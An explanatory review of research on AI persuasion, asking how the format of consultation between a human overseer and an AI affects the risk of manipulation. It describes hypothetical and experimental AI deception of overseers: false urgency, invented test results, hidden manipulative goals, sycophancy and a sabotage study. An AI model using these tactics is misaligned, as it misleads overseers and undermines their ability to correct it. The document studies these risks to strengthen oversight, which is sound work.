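# How the format of consultation between human overseers and AI affects the risk of manipulation

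## What is manipulation of an overseer, and which formats are being compared?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and to step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Many overseers have to consult the system itself, for instance to find out why it recommended something or what it tested beforehand. They can do so in writing, in a chat window, in a meeting with a fixed end, or through a colleague who reads the AI's output first. The format may affect how easily an AI that knows more than its overseer could mislead that person. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with voters, shoppers and negotiators, and applies only partly to overseers.

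### Overseers, persuasion and manipulation

An overseer is a person who must judge, approve or correct what an AI system says or does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into monitoring the system and intervening when it creates a risk. The work can be fast or slow, and several people often share it. A radiologist may correct an AI-written report on one patient as it comes in, while a developer reviews weeks of the same system's output to decide whether to retrain it.

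The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if the human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. An overseer whom an AI has misled into approving something is in much the same position, because their approval is real but doesn't protect anyone.

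Persuasion is communication that changes what someone believes or does, by good reasons or bad. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, rather than by reasons they can weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a case in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Suppose she plans to drive to a wedding and he would rather they took the train. If Irving shows her the timetable and the snow forecast, and she changes her mind after considering both, he has persuaded her without manipulating her. If he exaggerates the snow, or hints that she is a poor judge of road conditions until she leaves the decision to him, he has manipulated her. She takes the train in both cases, and that may even be the right choice.

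Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. If manipulation had to be hidden, a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone would not count. The trickery account covers Irving's exaggeration about the snow but not the nagging, and the pressure account does the reverse. The definition above stays close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, which counts both deception and playing on a supposed weakness. It doesn't explain what the two have in common, but it is useful for comparing formats because a format can help with one and not the other. For example, a night's delay may weaken pressure without correcting a false statement.

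The definition does not require intent. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments made public between January 2022 and October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues count only intentional attempts to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. But developers often train models on users' feedback, which can reward answers that win approval by misleading, and the result for an overseer is the same whether or not anybody planned it.

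### Why oversight is a hard case

Tonya can look up the forecast, but an overseer often has no comparable way to check what the AI says, because the AI has read more than a person could or has done the work itself. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs both the control to act and the understanding to see when intervention is needed. An overseer who gets that understanding from the AI is relying on the system they are supposed to oversee.

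This also removes a warning sign. Between friends, "you're not really the person to judge this" is recognisably manipulative, but when an AI says something similar to an overseer, it may be true.

Overseers who ignore the AI lose advice that is often right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters ranging from skin lesions to deepfake videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases, but when people's own judgement differed from correct AI advice, they adopted the advice only 34% of the time. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the AI answering first, which leaves people to sort good advice from bad, a task they do poorly. None of these systems was built to mislead. An AI that gave convincing arguments for its errors would presumably make the sorting harder.

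### Four formats for one decision

Suppose a manager must decide whether a software change is safe to release. The change alters how a company's payment system handles refunds. An AI wrote and tested it, and the manager cannot read all the code.

In an **asynchronous written exchange**, the two sides write and read at different times, and neither expects an immediate reply. The manager posts questions in the afternoon, reads the AI's answer the next morning with the test logs open, and may write back.

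In a **live chat**, each side expects a reply within seconds or minutes. The manager asks what happens if a refund fails halfway, gets an immediate answer, and bases the next question on it.

A **time-limited session** ends at a fixed time, whether or not the decision is due then. For example, the manager has twenty minutes with the AI, and the release may follow immediately or a week later.

In **mediated review**, another person, a group or another AI system examines or reworks the AI's output before or while the manager decides. For example, a senior engineer might read the test report and give the manager a summary that includes her own doubts.

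Each format combines several features that could vary separately. The table gives one plausible version of each for the refund change.

| Feature | Written exchange | Live chat | Time-limited session | Mediated review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Hours between messages | Seconds between messages | Seconds, against a clock | Depends on the engineer |
| Length of messages | Several pages | A paragraph or two | A paragraph or two | A summary with comments |
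| Chance to ask questions | Yes, but slowly | After every answer | Until time runs out | Mostly through the engineer |
| Deadline | The release date | The release date | Twenty minutes | The release date |
| Delay before the decision | At least a night | None, unless the manager adds one | None, or a week | As long as the review takes |
| Who else reads | Anyone with access to the thread | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | The engineer |
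| Record | The whole thread | A transcript, if someone keeps it | A transcript or notes | The report and the comments |

Almost any cell in the table could change while the format kept its name. A live chat can use long, dense messages or short ones, and this matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI limited to human speed and message length only tied with coached experts. Access to outside sources also varies. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people chat with an AI about public policy for at least five exchanges. They barred participants from leaving the browser window, because the charities in the experiment were invented and a search would have revealed this. A live chat is much safer for a manager who has the test logs open in another window.

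Formats can overlap. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat window that flags manipulative tactics during the conversation, so it is both live chat and mediated review.

An AI can also change the format of a consultation while it is under way. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, includes a tactic called "false urgency", which uses phrases such as "must act immediately" to take away the user's time to reflect and cross-check. For example, an AI could impose a deadline on an unhurried written exchange by telling the manager that customers will lose money unless the change goes out tonight. The manager needs to know about a real deadline, but a false one removes the format's main protection, and the manager may have no quick way to tell whether the claim is true.

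Comparing a study of chat with a study of written messages is risky. Noels and colleagues list five factors behind an AI's persuasiveness: the mode of interaction, the model's scale, the instructions it is given, any personalisation, and whether readers know that an AI wrote the text. Studies that differ in the first usually differ in some of the others too.

### Two ways of measuring influence

Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after they see the AI's argument. The percentage-point shift is the average change in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus the average change in a control group. Suppose a group of managers rates the statement "this change is safe to release" at 50 before a chat with the AI and 64 after it, while a control group that never talks to the AI goes from 50 to 52. The shift is then 12 points.

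The other measure is discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It measures how well someone tells true from false items, separately from any general tendency to say yes. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception and which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to overseers. For someone taking advice from an AI, a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. Then

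d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. A person who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often scores 0. One who accepts 84% of the correct advice and 16% of the wrong scores about 2.

People in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled did far worse than that. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, so their false-alarm rate was 20%. These rates give z-values of −0.41 and −0.84, and a d′ of 0.43.

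Now imagine a friendlier chat window that makes the same people readier to agree, so that they accept 66% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong. Their d′ is 0.41, practically unchanged. They catch more of the AI's good advice and let through far more of its bad advice, but they are no better at telling one from the other. What has moved is their threshold, which researchers call response bias and calculate as

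c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative c means a tendency to accept it. In the example, c falls from 0.63 to −0.21. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI-assisted decisions usually report accuracy and agreement with the AI, and so miss whether the design of the interaction has moved this threshold. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a bad release does.

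### Why a change of opinion does not show manipulation

Honest advice changes minds too. If the refund change is safe and the AI explains why, the manager's confidence should rise, and a format that prevented this would be bad. The size of a shift in opinion is therefore not enough, alone, to tell whether manipulation caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists a study of 2,190 people in which three-turn conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and another in which AI-written political propaganda shifted opinion by 21.2 points.

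Akbulut and colleagues came closer to a direct test, in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave an AI a hidden goal and told it either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was told not to deceive. Both versions influenced people more than one-sided information cards did in that task, with no significant difference between the two. However, the version told to manipulate strengthened people's existing beliefs more in the financial task and reversed more of them in the health task. For this reason, they call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative cues separately.

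It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook manipulation because the overseer's decision didn't change. For example, an AI might use an invented test result to reassure a manager who already meant to approve the release.

An opinion shift is more informative when the experimenters know which way the AI is trying to move opinions. Smith and colleagues gave their AI a harmful hidden objective and measured how far opinions moved towards it. For overseers, d′ is usually the better measure because it reflects whether they accept wrong answers. But measuring d′ requires knowing the right answers, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but rarely possible when an AI is about to be released.

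### The International AI Safety Report on manipulation

In the Safety Report, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues conclude that in experiments AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds. Four months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* extended this finding to experts. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. They also note that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, and that evidence for every proposed remedy is mixed. Labelling text as AI-generated has not proved effective against manipulation. People who know AI well or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as others, so an overseer's experience may not be a reliable safeguard.

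Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why influence may be weaker in real life: reaching people is expensive, being wrong has more serious consequences for them than in an experiment, and they hear competing views. The expense of reaching people doesn't protect an overseer, whose job is to read the AI's output. Whether the overseer hears competing views depends on the format, since the senior engineer supplies one that would be missing from a private chat.

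They mainly discuss people who misuse AI to manipulate others, but mention that manipulation could also help an AI system evade human control. The experiment in their table closest to an overseer's situation is a study of sabotage, in which 108 people worked for half an hour on realistic tasks with 40,000-word documents and a $30 incentive. The AI's influence raised the participants' error rate by 40 percentage points. The study was small and had no human saboteur for comparison, but it measured mistakes in the work itself, while most of the others measured opinions.

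## Is a conversation with an AI more persuasive than a written message?

In the largest experiment to compare the two, a chat with an AI shifted people's opinions by about three points more than a short text by the same AI. Smaller experiments found no clear difference, and Noels and colleagues describe the direct comparisons so far as mixed. This matters to the manager deciding on the refund change, because an obvious precaution is to ask the AI for a written report instead of talking to it.

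There are good reasons to expect a conversation to be more persuasive than a written message. An AI in a chat can answer a person's actual objections, while the author of a message has to guess them. Replying also makes people think about the argument. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory in psychology, people who think an argument through change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. But people who think hard about an argument also come up with counterarguments, so the theory doesn't imply that conversation will always persuade more.

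### Where conversation came out ahead

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The experiments mainly tested what makes an AI persuasive, but the first and third also compared chat with written text as a preliminary check. Some participants chatted with an AI instructed to argue for one side of a political issue, while others read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI. Before and after, they rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100. Participants could leave the chat after two of a maximum of ten turns without losing their fee, but the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

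With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the chat moved opinions 2.94 points further than the text (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65). About 3% of participants dropped out before giving their final ratings. When the researchers assumed that they hadn't changed their minds, the differences were 3.09 and 3.44 points, so dropouts don't explain the result.

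Hackenburg and colleagues express the chat's lead over the text as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Dividing each lead in points by its percentage implies an effect of 7.2 points for GPT-4o's text and 6.9 for GPT-4.5's, and so about 10 points for each chat. The measured effects for GPT-4.5 match this. For GPT-4o, their supplement also gives lower figures, 6.05 points for the text and 8.80 for the chat. These seem to cover only the people who answered a second survey a month later. By then, the two formats were equally persuasive.

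A manager who rated "this change is safe to release" at 50 would end up at about 57 after reading the message and 60 after the chat. A message that takes about a minute to read had roughly two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

### Where conversation made no clear difference

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, set out to test the theory that engaging with an argument makes it more persuasive. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one with 1,819 people on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting opinion, in one of four ways:

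- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views, known as microtargeting
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the AI asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change

Two control groups read about board games or chatted about them with the AI.

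The researchers predicted that persuasiveness would rise in that order, but it didn't. The treatments moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, and the generic message was about as persuasive as the argument in conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment and had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. The experiments had enough participants to detect a difference of two points between treatments, and a later calculation put the smallest detectable difference nearer 1.5 points.

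Argyle and colleagues also checked that the formats carried similar arguments by having another model summarise the AI's core argument to each participant in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily across the four treatments, but they don't show how many facts the AI used or how much it wrote. The conversational AI had an advantage over the generic message because it knew the participant's background, but it still wasn't clearly more persuasive.

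Motivational interviewing had a weak effect. In that condition, the researchers told the AI not to introduce new arguments, so participants got plenty of interaction but little information. If interaction were persuasive in itself, this treatment should have done better.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, also found no difference between conversations and written messages, in an experiment in Hebrew with 200 people. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either discussed all five with a partner on Telegram or read a paragraph the partner had written about each. Half had a human partner and half had a GPT-4 bot, and they knew which. The 50 people who chatted with the bot changed 48 of their 250 answers (19.2%), and the 50 who read its paragraphs changed 46 (18.4%).

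This experiment is weak evidence that the formats are equally persuasive. The researchers assigned the bot's opinions at random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start, and they counted every changed answer, even those that didn't move towards the bot's view. They also had no control group to show how many answers people change when they simply take the questionnaire twice. If that number is large, it could easily hide a modest effect of format.

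Participants' self-rated confidence in their answers rose significantly after a chat with the bot but not after reading its paragraphs. However, in the statistical model that best fitted the data, the change was the same for both formats, so the difference may be due to chance. A larger experiment would be worthwhile, because an overseer who leaves a chat more confident but no better informed will probably check less.

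*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It compared eight results from single messages with four from conversations and found no significant difference (p = 0.525). Elsewhere, the paper lists seven single-message results and five conversation results.

Each result in this analysis is the difference in persuasiveness between an AI and a human who used the same format. At best, the analysis tests whether conversation helps AIs more than it helps humans, so it cannot show that chat and text persuade equally well. Suppose that AIs and humans both move opinions by 5 points in writing and by 8 points in conversation. The difference between them is zero in each format, so the analysis would find no effect of format, even though conversation is more persuasive.

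Hölbling and colleagues' results are inconclusive on whether a conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Conversation came out well ahead only after they adjusted for the model and the topic, and they warn that 12 results are too few to support so many adjustments. The conversations in their sample all used GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, while most of the single messages came from the older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With so few studies, it is hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

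### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that tested both formats directly. One of them, a small 2026 experiment discussed below, kept the facts the same in both formats.

| Experiment | Written version | Chat | Result for text | Result for chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200 words | About 7 turns and 9 minutes | 6.05 points | 8.80 points |
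| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200 words | About 7 turns and 9 minutes | 6.9 points | 10.5 points |
| Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 | One generic message | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | Roughly 2.5 to 4 points | Roughly 2.5 to 4 points |
| Havin and Kleinman, GPT-4 | Five paragraphs | Open-ended, on five questions | 18.4% of answers changed | 19.2% of answers changed |
| Small 2026 experiment | Essay with five facts | Same five facts, up to 25 minutes | 29% said the topic mattered more to them | 79% said so |

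The first two experiments could both be right, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found gaps of about three points between conversation and text, while Argyle and colleagues found no clear gap and could have detected one of two points. Every format moved opinions less in Argyle and colleagues' American experiments. If conversation adds 41% to 52% to a text's effect, it would add only 1.0 to 2.1 points to a text that moves opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and most of that range is too small for them to have detected reliably. However, their single messages sometimes did slightly better than their conversations, which would be a little surprising if conversation had even a small real advantage.

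A weaker model could explain why both conversations and messages had less effect in the American experiments, which used GPT-4. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two newer models, versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them, and the later version moved opinions 3.5 points further in conversation. But a better model should also write better messages, so model strength can explain why conversation had a lead in only one set of experiments only if better models improve more at conversation than at writing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may be so, but their data provide little evidence on this because conversation's leads with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are similar and the confidence intervals overlap.

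**Topic.** Argyle and colleagues deliberately chose two divisive issues. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten issues with moderate initial support in their first experiment and nearly 700 in their third. Many Americans have probably heard most of the arguments about immigration already, so an AI may have little new to tell them after its opening message. On a less familiar subject, each turn could bring in something the person hasn't considered. The refund change is closer to a less familiar subject, since the manager knows only part of what the AI knows about it.

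The number of turns explains little, because six turns and an average of seven are nearly the same. Time spent is a more likely explanation. The British chats lasted nine minutes on average, while the American participants spent between a few seconds and a few minutes on their messages or conversations.

Conversation might have been more persuasive in the British experiments partly, or even mostly, because it gave people more text to read. If they spent half of their nine minutes reading, at an ordinary 240 words a minute, they read over a thousand words by the AI, while the comparison group read 200.

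A rough calculation suggests that extra facts explain only part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call "information density", and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need ten more claims than the text to gain a three-point lead, but the average conversation in their experiments had only 5.6 claims in total. The calculation is imprecise because this average covers many models and sets of instructions, and the 0.30 figure comes from conversations alone. Still, something else may also contribute, such as the AI's ability to answer objections.

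Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, dealt with part of this problem by giving people the same facts in every format. They picked five arguments and five supporting facts in favour of either recycling or public transport. An AI presented them in an essay, a chat or a text-based adventure game. Participants in the chat and the game could finish only once the AI had used all five facts.

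Afterwards, 79% of the chat group said that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group. The difference was smaller for belief that recycling or public transport does any good, at 69% against 57%. In each group, 29% reported an increased intention to act.

Each of these two groups had 14 people, so 79% and 29% correspond to 11 people and 4 people. Alavi and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of whether their attitudes had changed, and people who enjoyed an experience may overstate its influence. Participants rated the chat the most enjoyable on average, although the researchers didn't find a significant difference. They also didn't match the formats for length or time, so someone in the chat could spend up to 25 minutes on facts that fit into a short essay. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a conversation can persuade people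 more than a written message with the same facts.

The adventure game was as interactive as the chat, but only 14% of players said the topic had become more important to them, a smaller share than in the essay group. Like the motivational interview, the game suggests that interaction alone is not enough to make a format more persuasive.

### What a fair test would hold constant

To find out whether conversation itself persuades, researchers would need to use the same model, instructions and claims for the people who talk with the AI and the people who read its written message. The AI would also need to have the same kinds of information about each participant and write the same number of words. Time is harder to control, because researchers can keep a text on the screen for nine minutes but can't make anyone read it for that long. It would be better to record how long people actually spend.

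The number of words is also a problem, because nobody knows in advance how long a chat will be. Psychologists have a standard solution called a yoked design. Each person who chats with the AI is paired with someone in a second group, who reads everything the AI wrote in that chat but cannot reply. A third group reads the usual 200 words.

Suppose the short text moved opinions by 7 points, the transcript by 9.5 and the chat by 10.5. The chat would lead the short text by 3.5 points, of which 2.5 would come from the extra material and 1 from taking part in the conversation and getting answers to one's own questions. If the transcript moved opinions by only 7 points, the extra material would have made no difference.

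A transcript of someone else's conversation is awkward to read, and this alone could make it less persuasive. To avoid this problem, a fourth group could read a report that the AI wrote from the same claims. That group would also most closely resemble a manager reading a test report.

Such an experiment would have to be large. The GPT-4.5 comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues involved about 3,550 people and measured the difference between formats with a standard error of 0.54 points. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference requires a standard error of about 0.36, and therefore roughly 8,000 people for each pair of formats compared. Most of the experiments described here were far smaller.

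The unmatched comparison is still useful because real chats contain more text than short messages. A manager who wants to know which of two existing formats will influence her more needs the total effect, whatever its cause. The matched comparison matters when she wants to change the format, for instance by limiting the length of the AI's replies.

### A long report is not a short message

None of the written texts in these experiments resembles what an overseer normally reads. The refund report is several pages long and might contain dozens of claims about what the AI tested and found. The experiments with 200-word messages can't show whether a report like that would be more or less persuasive than a chat. If much of the persuasion comes from the amount of information, a long report could be at least as persuasive as a nine-minute chat. It could also be less persuasive, because readers skim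 long documents and may miss the best arguments, especially when tired.

The manager can also write back, which the reader of a static message cannot do. In an asynchronous written exchange, the AI can read her objection overnight and reply the next morning. Being able to answer objections is one of the AI's main advantages in a chat, so the exchange may be more persuasive than experiments with static messages suggest. The delay also gives the manager time to open the test logs and check what the AI wrote, which should help her reject false claims and accept true ones. Experiments that measure only how far opinions move on political issues would miss that benefit.

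Studies with paid participants may also overstate how persuasive conversation would be among the general public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a median conversation of 14 minutes and notes that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. That difficulty protects voters, who can stop when they get bored, more than it protects overseers.

A three-point advantage for chat over text would not affect most decisions. If the manager approves a release whenever her confidence in its safety reaches 90, and she starts at 50, she will not approve it whether the text raises her confidence to 57 or the chat raises it to 60. If she starts at 81, the same shifts would take her to 88 with the text and 91 with the chat, so only the chat would lead her to approve. Overseers are likely to consult the AI most when they are undecided, so borderline cases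 may be common.

If a manager worries that the AI may mislead her, these experiments give her a modest reason to prefer a half-page summary to a nine-minute chat. However, the summary leaves out details that could help her spot a problem. The experiments don't yet give her a reason to think that a twenty-page report would influence her less than the chat.

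## Which features of a live AI conversation do the persuading?

Much of the persuasive power of a chat with an AI seems to come from the number of facts in its replies. The speed of the replies may matter too, but the best experiment on this question changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. If the number of facts matters most, the manager deciding on the refund change could keep the chat and limit how much the AI tells her. If speed matters more, she would be better off with a written exchange because the replies come more slowly, though they may also be longer.

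### AI against debaters and canvassers

That experiment is one of four in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The first three experiments measured how far the conversations shifted opinions on British policy. The AIs were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade people by giving them information. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

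Some of the human persuaders were highly skilled. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

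| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the most persuasive human in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's.

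In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 17.2p more than the control group.

### Shorter and slower replies

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only one point, an increase that could be due to chance.

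The researchers also tested the AI with limits on its speed and reply length. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply, and the target was an average of 51 words. Because the models followed word limits only loosely, the researchers reset the requested length every day. For example, if replies in the first 40% of the data averaged 60 words, they would request 45 words from then on to bring the overall average to 51.

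The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5) and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. People talked with both versions of the AI for about six and a half turns, so shorter conversations don't explain the difference. The restricted AI still had most of the effect, moving opinions by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted AI in this experiment.

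Participants' ratings suggest that the restriction weakened the AI's arguments and informativeness more than its rapport with them. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only six or seven. Participants also found the restricted AI more human than the unrestricted one.

### How much do facts explain?

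The researchers' explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. An automated system that picked out each claim and looked it up on the web found about 37 claims per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 is associated with about the same gain in persuasive effect as going from 10 to 20.

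The high R² is less conclusive than it looks because it describes group averages rather than individual conversations. The groups also differed in other ways that are associated with making more claims, such as writing faster and at greater length.

The restricted AI fits the pattern rather badly. The coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, judging by the size of their improvement, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. Between the debaters and the unrestricted AI, the number of claims doubled three times and the effect rose by 4.1 points, or about 1.4 points per doubling. At that rate, cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced its effect by about 2.2 points, roughly half the actual drop. This is a rough calculation from uncertain averages, but it leaves open the possibility that the delay caused some of the drop, or that humans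 have an advantage that makes up for having fewer facts.

Another experiment makes it easier to separate the effect of facts from the effect of length. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories in three turns. The standard version wrote 1,226 words and made about 26 claims. A version told to be as short as possible while staying persuasive wrote 588 words with 17.7 claims, and was about as effective. A third version, which avoided facts, wrote 829 words with 7.1 claims. Its effect was much smaller, even though it wrote more than the concise version.

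So words without facts don't seem to persuade people much, and an AI can lose half its words without losing much influence. That is a problem for a manager who plans to cap the length of replies. The concise AI kept two thirds of its claims by packing them more tightly. The restricted AI in the experiment with the debaters also packed its claims more tightly. Over a whole conversation, it wrote about 83% fewer words than the unrestricted one but made only 68% fewer claims. A limit on the number of claims would be more direct than a limit on words, though harder to enforce.

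Flattery appears to matter less than facts. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) analysed spoken conversations between GPT-4o and people in Britain about whether feminism has gone too far. In every group, at least 87% of conversations contained sycophancy, defined here as agreement or softened disagreement that leaves the user's view unchallenged. People who received it felt the AI was more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further than those of people who didn't. However, so few conversations lacked sycophancy that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

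Appeals to authority may even make an AI less persuasive. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI. Opinions moved less when the AI appealed more to authority, both among the 32 people in their main text group and in 750 debates from an earlier study. These are correlations, and an AI might fall back on authority when it is already failing to convince someone.

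### Length or delay?

The restricted AI's replies were shorter and slower to arrive, so the experiment can't show which change made it less persuasive. It would have helped to add one group that got 294-word replies after a 92-second wait and another that got 51-word replies immediately.

The delay may have mattered. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of counterarguments. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each short reply has time to do both. But people also draw conclusions from the wait, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which ones.

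In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice tasks, with answers that began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful, and participants often took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. If that held at 92 seconds, the delay would have made the restricted AI more credible, and the loss from shorter replies would be larger than 4.2 points. By contrast, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made virtual characters seem less competent, and that most participants preferred a delay of 1.5 seconds to one of 6.5. Neither experiment measured persuasion or tested a delay close to 92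 seconds.

Readers can judge the same text much more favourably when it appears gradually than when it appears all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. The site sometimes showed a new answer word by word as the model wrote it, and sometimes showed a stored answer all at once. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

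Among answers that appeared gradually, however, Chen and colleagues found no evidence that slower ones were more convincing. Each doubling of the wait also made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. For an overseer, that could matter more than the vote, because a manager who gives up after one slow answer doesn't find out what happens when a refund fails halfway.

An overnight wait, which gives her time to check the test logs, is also very different from a 92-second one. So even if the delay caused most of the 4.2-point loss, we can't infer much from the experiment with the debaters about how well a real written exchange would protect her.

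### True claims and false claims

The restriction removed true claims along with false ones, and participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mostly couldn't spot the false claims that remained, which weakens the case for the restriction. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and were just as strongly associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

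In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the methods that made an AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. An overseer therefore can't assume that a more persuasive AI is better informed.

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, is more optimistic. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, he argues that if facts are what persuade people, this is good news for human reasonableness. An AI that won people over with flattery would indeed be more worrying, but being persuaded by factual claims is reasonable only if most of the claims are true, or if people discount the false ones.

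If the AI made fewer claims, an overseer would probably be less inclined to accept whatever it recommends, but no better at telling good advice from bad. She could even become worse at it if the missing claims included the one that would have revealed a bug.

The shorter list helps if she checks a larger share of it. Suppose each claim about the refund change takes five minutes to verify. Checking 37 claims would take her about three hours, and checking 12 would take one. Few managers will spend three hours checking a routine release, but some will spend one hour.

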